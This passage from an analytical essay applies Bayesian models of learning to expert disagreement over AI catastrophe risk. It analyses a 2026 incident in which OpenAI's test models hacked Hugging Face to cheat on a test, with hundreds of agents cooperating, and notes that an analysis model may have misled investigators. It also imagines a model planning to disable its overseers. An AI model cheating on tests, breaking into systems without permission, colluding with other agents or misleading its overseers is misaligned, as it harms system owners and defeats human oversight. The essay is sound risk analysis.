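Theoretical arguments have supplied little evidence so far, at least to sceptics, whose median odds rose by a factor of only 1.2 during the study. A commenter on a summary of the study suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory because there is no precedent. Another agreed that this probably explains why the arguments are long, but said it is no reason to trust them. If a complicated argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, the second commenter wrote, it is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. A published argument is also available to everyone, so it is not a private signal.

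Safety tests can give stronger evidence, but mostly of danger. One failure shows that a system can fail. Even if a system passes 3,000 independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about one in a thousand, which would mean about a thousand failures in a million uses.

A record without disaster is weaker evidence still. Suppose that a catastrophe, if one is coming, is equally likely to begin in any year from 2027 to 2100. Ten quiet years would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.16 and would lower a 25% estimate to 22.4%. The record alone would not reach a ratio of 33 until 2098. Quiet years are stronger evidence if the risk is concentrated early. Someone who places half of the risk in the next ten years should lower a 25% estimate to 14% if they pass quietly.

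### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a stronger, unreleased one. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the models exploited at least three previously unknown security flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI noticed the attack on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the last agents.

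Some experts found this very alarming. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", because the agents had cooperated so well and even sacrificed themselves for the group. He quoted Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how serious the incident was, not putting the chance of a takeover above 50%.

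Others drew almost the opposite conclusion. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who said the agent had done what it was asked and had "not gone rogue". In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf blames the company for neglecting basic engineering practices. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) argues that the real lesson is that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes.

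These people disagree more about how likely such an incident was than about what happened. Someone who thinks it had a 60% chance of occurring by now if AI is heading for catastrophe, and a 10% chance otherwise, should multiply their odds of catastrophe by six. Someone who thinks careless testing would have produced it in either case should barely change their odds.

To move a sceptic from 0.12% to 20%, the incident would have to be less than 0.5% likely in a world without a catastrophe, even if it were certain to occur in a world with one. That is hard to believe. Epoch AI points out that earlier tests had already shown that such models could carry out attacks like this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* adds that the agents were taking a hacking test, that OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards, and that AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for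 years.

But Epoch AI's argument covers only what the models were able to do. It does much less to explain why hundreds of agents chose to do it together, and Epoch AI published the argument before investigators had described that cooperation. The incident therefore seems to be evidence of danger, with a ratio well above one for many people but far below 208.

Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, recalls that people first thought the Hugging Face incident could end the debate with sceptics. Three months later, he argued that the agents had simply not been properly restricted. Even the facts may depend on AI, since the newsletter Platformer reports that METR's investigators used a model to analyse the agents' records and could not rule out that it had misled them.

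The incident also shows the value and limits of inside knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so outsiders could not have tested it. Yet OpenAI's staff missed the attack as it happened, and they told the public two days after they noticed. Insiders had a private signal only for those two days, although they may still know details that the company hasn't published.

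### Is there a limit?

The argument that private beliefs are bounded has four premises.

1. The strength of evidence depends on how likely it is if a catastrophe is coming and how likely it is otherwise.
2. No AI catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody can count how often one follows a given kind of evidence. Experts have to get both likelihoods from a theory of how AI and society will behave.
3. Any such theory may be wrong, and if it is, the evidence might have appeared in either case.
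4. Some of this doubt remains, however striking the evidence.

Suppose an expert's theory implies that a test result will appear if and only if a catastrophe is coming. If the expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the theory is wrong, and in that case the result would appear whether or not a catastrophe was coming, the likelihood ratio is 1 to 0.05, or only 20. In general, a chance e that the theory is wrong limits the ratio to 1/e. A ratio of 33 requires e to be no more than 3%, and a ratio of 208 requires it to be below 0.5%.

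Experts' theories differ so much that doubts this small are hard to justify. Field found that AI experts tend to see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. About half of those surveyed agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off AI that behaves badly. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates the disputed premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A new test result could settle a factual premise, but not a definitional one such as what counts as a catastrophe.

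People can even disagree about which way evidence points. As the table shows, two deadly AI incidents would make the median sceptic more worried and the median concerned participant less worried. Such incidents would show that AI is dangerous, but they might also lead governments to act. The concerned group's median rose to 37% in a version of the question meant to take about ten minutes and fell to 17% in one meant to take about an hour, though some of this difference may be chance because the group had only 11 people.

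The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because experts can test their theories too. If a theory correctly predicts many smaller failures that rival theories rule out, we should doubt it less. The ceiling is also higher than 1/e if the evidence would be surprising under the rival theories as well. For example, an insider might find that an unreleased model was planning to disable its overseers, and several laboratories might reproduce the finding. Strong evidence against catastrophe might be a rigorous argument that a design is safe, with assumptions that others could check.

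Those who believe in a limit can reply that even such findings concern one system or design, while the question is what will happen to humanity by 2100. Other companies might build something less safe, or people might stop a dangerous system in time. Even with an agreed solution to alignment, the median concerned participant would still put the risk of catastrophe at 2%. But the theorem for unbounded beliefs requires only that ever stronger evidence be possible, however rare, and no study of the evidence seen so far can rule that out.

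Data therefore can't settle the exact question, as they couldn't for the farmers. A limit in the tens seems a reasonable working assumption for the next few years. This assumption is based on what 22 people said would change their minds and on the reaction to one serious incident, so a single clear discovery could overturn it.

### If only one side can be proved

A government doesn't need to know the exact risk to choose a policy. As with excludability, it is enough that evidence could make people abandon the wrong policy. Suppose experts support strict precautions if they think the probability of catastrophe is above 5%, and those who decide later see only whether earlier experts supported the precautions.

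Danger may be easier to demonstrate than safety. Suppose evidence of danger can be arbitrarily strong, but the strongest evidence of safety has a ratio of 16, like the alignment solution in the table. A false consensus that AI is safe would eventually break, because someone would get strong enough evidence against it. But a false consensus that AI is dangerous could last, because once the social belief in a catastrophe passed 46%, no expert's evidence could bring it below 5%, and everyone would go on supporting precautions. In the farmers' model, if AI is in fact safe, a line that starts at 20% has up to a 30% chance of ending in this false consensus. People would then needlessly give up much of the benefit of AI.

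But the decisive evidence of danger might be the catastrophe itself, which would come too late to use. Evidence of danger would then be bounded for anyone who could still act. If the strongest usable evidence had a ratio of 13, like the two deadly incidents, a false consensus that AI is safe could last once the social belief fell below 0.4%. The sceptics' median is already lower, at 0.12%. Evidence of this strength would raise it to only 1.5%, and the sceptics would still oppose the precautions.

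The Hugging Face break-in partly fits both cases. It showed that AI agents can attack real systems without permission, whereas no test could have shown as clearly that they never would. But it could not show whether people would stop a more capable group of agents in time. A demonstration that came closer to settling that question would be more dangerous to carry out.

### Where the model fits badly

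A limit on each expert's evidence would matter less if experts published honest, precise probabilities, because weak evidence can then accumulate. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 256, which is enough to raise someone's estimate from 0.12% to 23.5%. If all eight experts had drawn on the same report, the combined ratio would be only 2, and the estimate should rise only to 0.24%.

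AI experts are often closer to the second case because they read the same test results and incident investigations. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that private signals are independent given the state, as do Smith and Sørensen in their theorem on unbounded beliefs. Without that independence, another expert may add no new evidence, and an endless line of experts may never learn the truth. Mossel and colleagues also rely on independent signals to show that people who agree have found the answer their pooled evidence supports.

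The risk also depends on what people do about it. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates in 2023 gave the growing policy response as a reason. One of them lowered theirs from 60% to 30%. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post written after the Hugging Face incident, suggests that the shock might finally make politicians act.

When experts' estimates affect the risk itself, a stable, correct consensus can be impossible. Suppose the risk is 20% without precautions and 2% with them, and governments take precautions only if experts agree that the risk is above 5%. If experts agree on 20%, governments take precautions and the risk falls to 2%, but if experts agree on 2%, governments take none and the risk is 20%. The proof that beliefs settle on the truth no longer applies, because it assumes a state that nobody's choices can change. Experts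 can avoid the problem by giving separate estimates of the risk with and without precautions.

AI systems also change much faster than seeds. Epoch AI found that the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos were far above the earlier trend, so tests of older models would have been a poor guide to them. Asking whether today's AI is dangerous is therefore like learning about a state that keeps switching, where people can approach certainty only if switches are rare. The question of whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 stays the same, but old evidence still becomes less relevant to it. The theorem on unbounded beliefs therefore applies less well here, because it relies on an endless supply of signals about the same state.

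Finally, nobody will see the outcome in time to learn from it. The theorem requires people to know how likely each signal is in each state, though not to see outcomes, since the farmers learned from choices alone. Farmers could learn those likelihoods from past harvests, but AI experts have no past catastrophes to learn from, so they may be using a misspecified model without any way to find out. Bohren and Hauser's guarantee that small mistakes do little harm is of limited help here, because nobody can tell whether the mistakes are small.

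Short-term forecasts can fill only part of this gap. Neither side has the better record in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, but most of the questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study will have answers by 2030. The researchers leave open how far anyone should trust one side's estimate for 2100, even if that side does much better on those questions.
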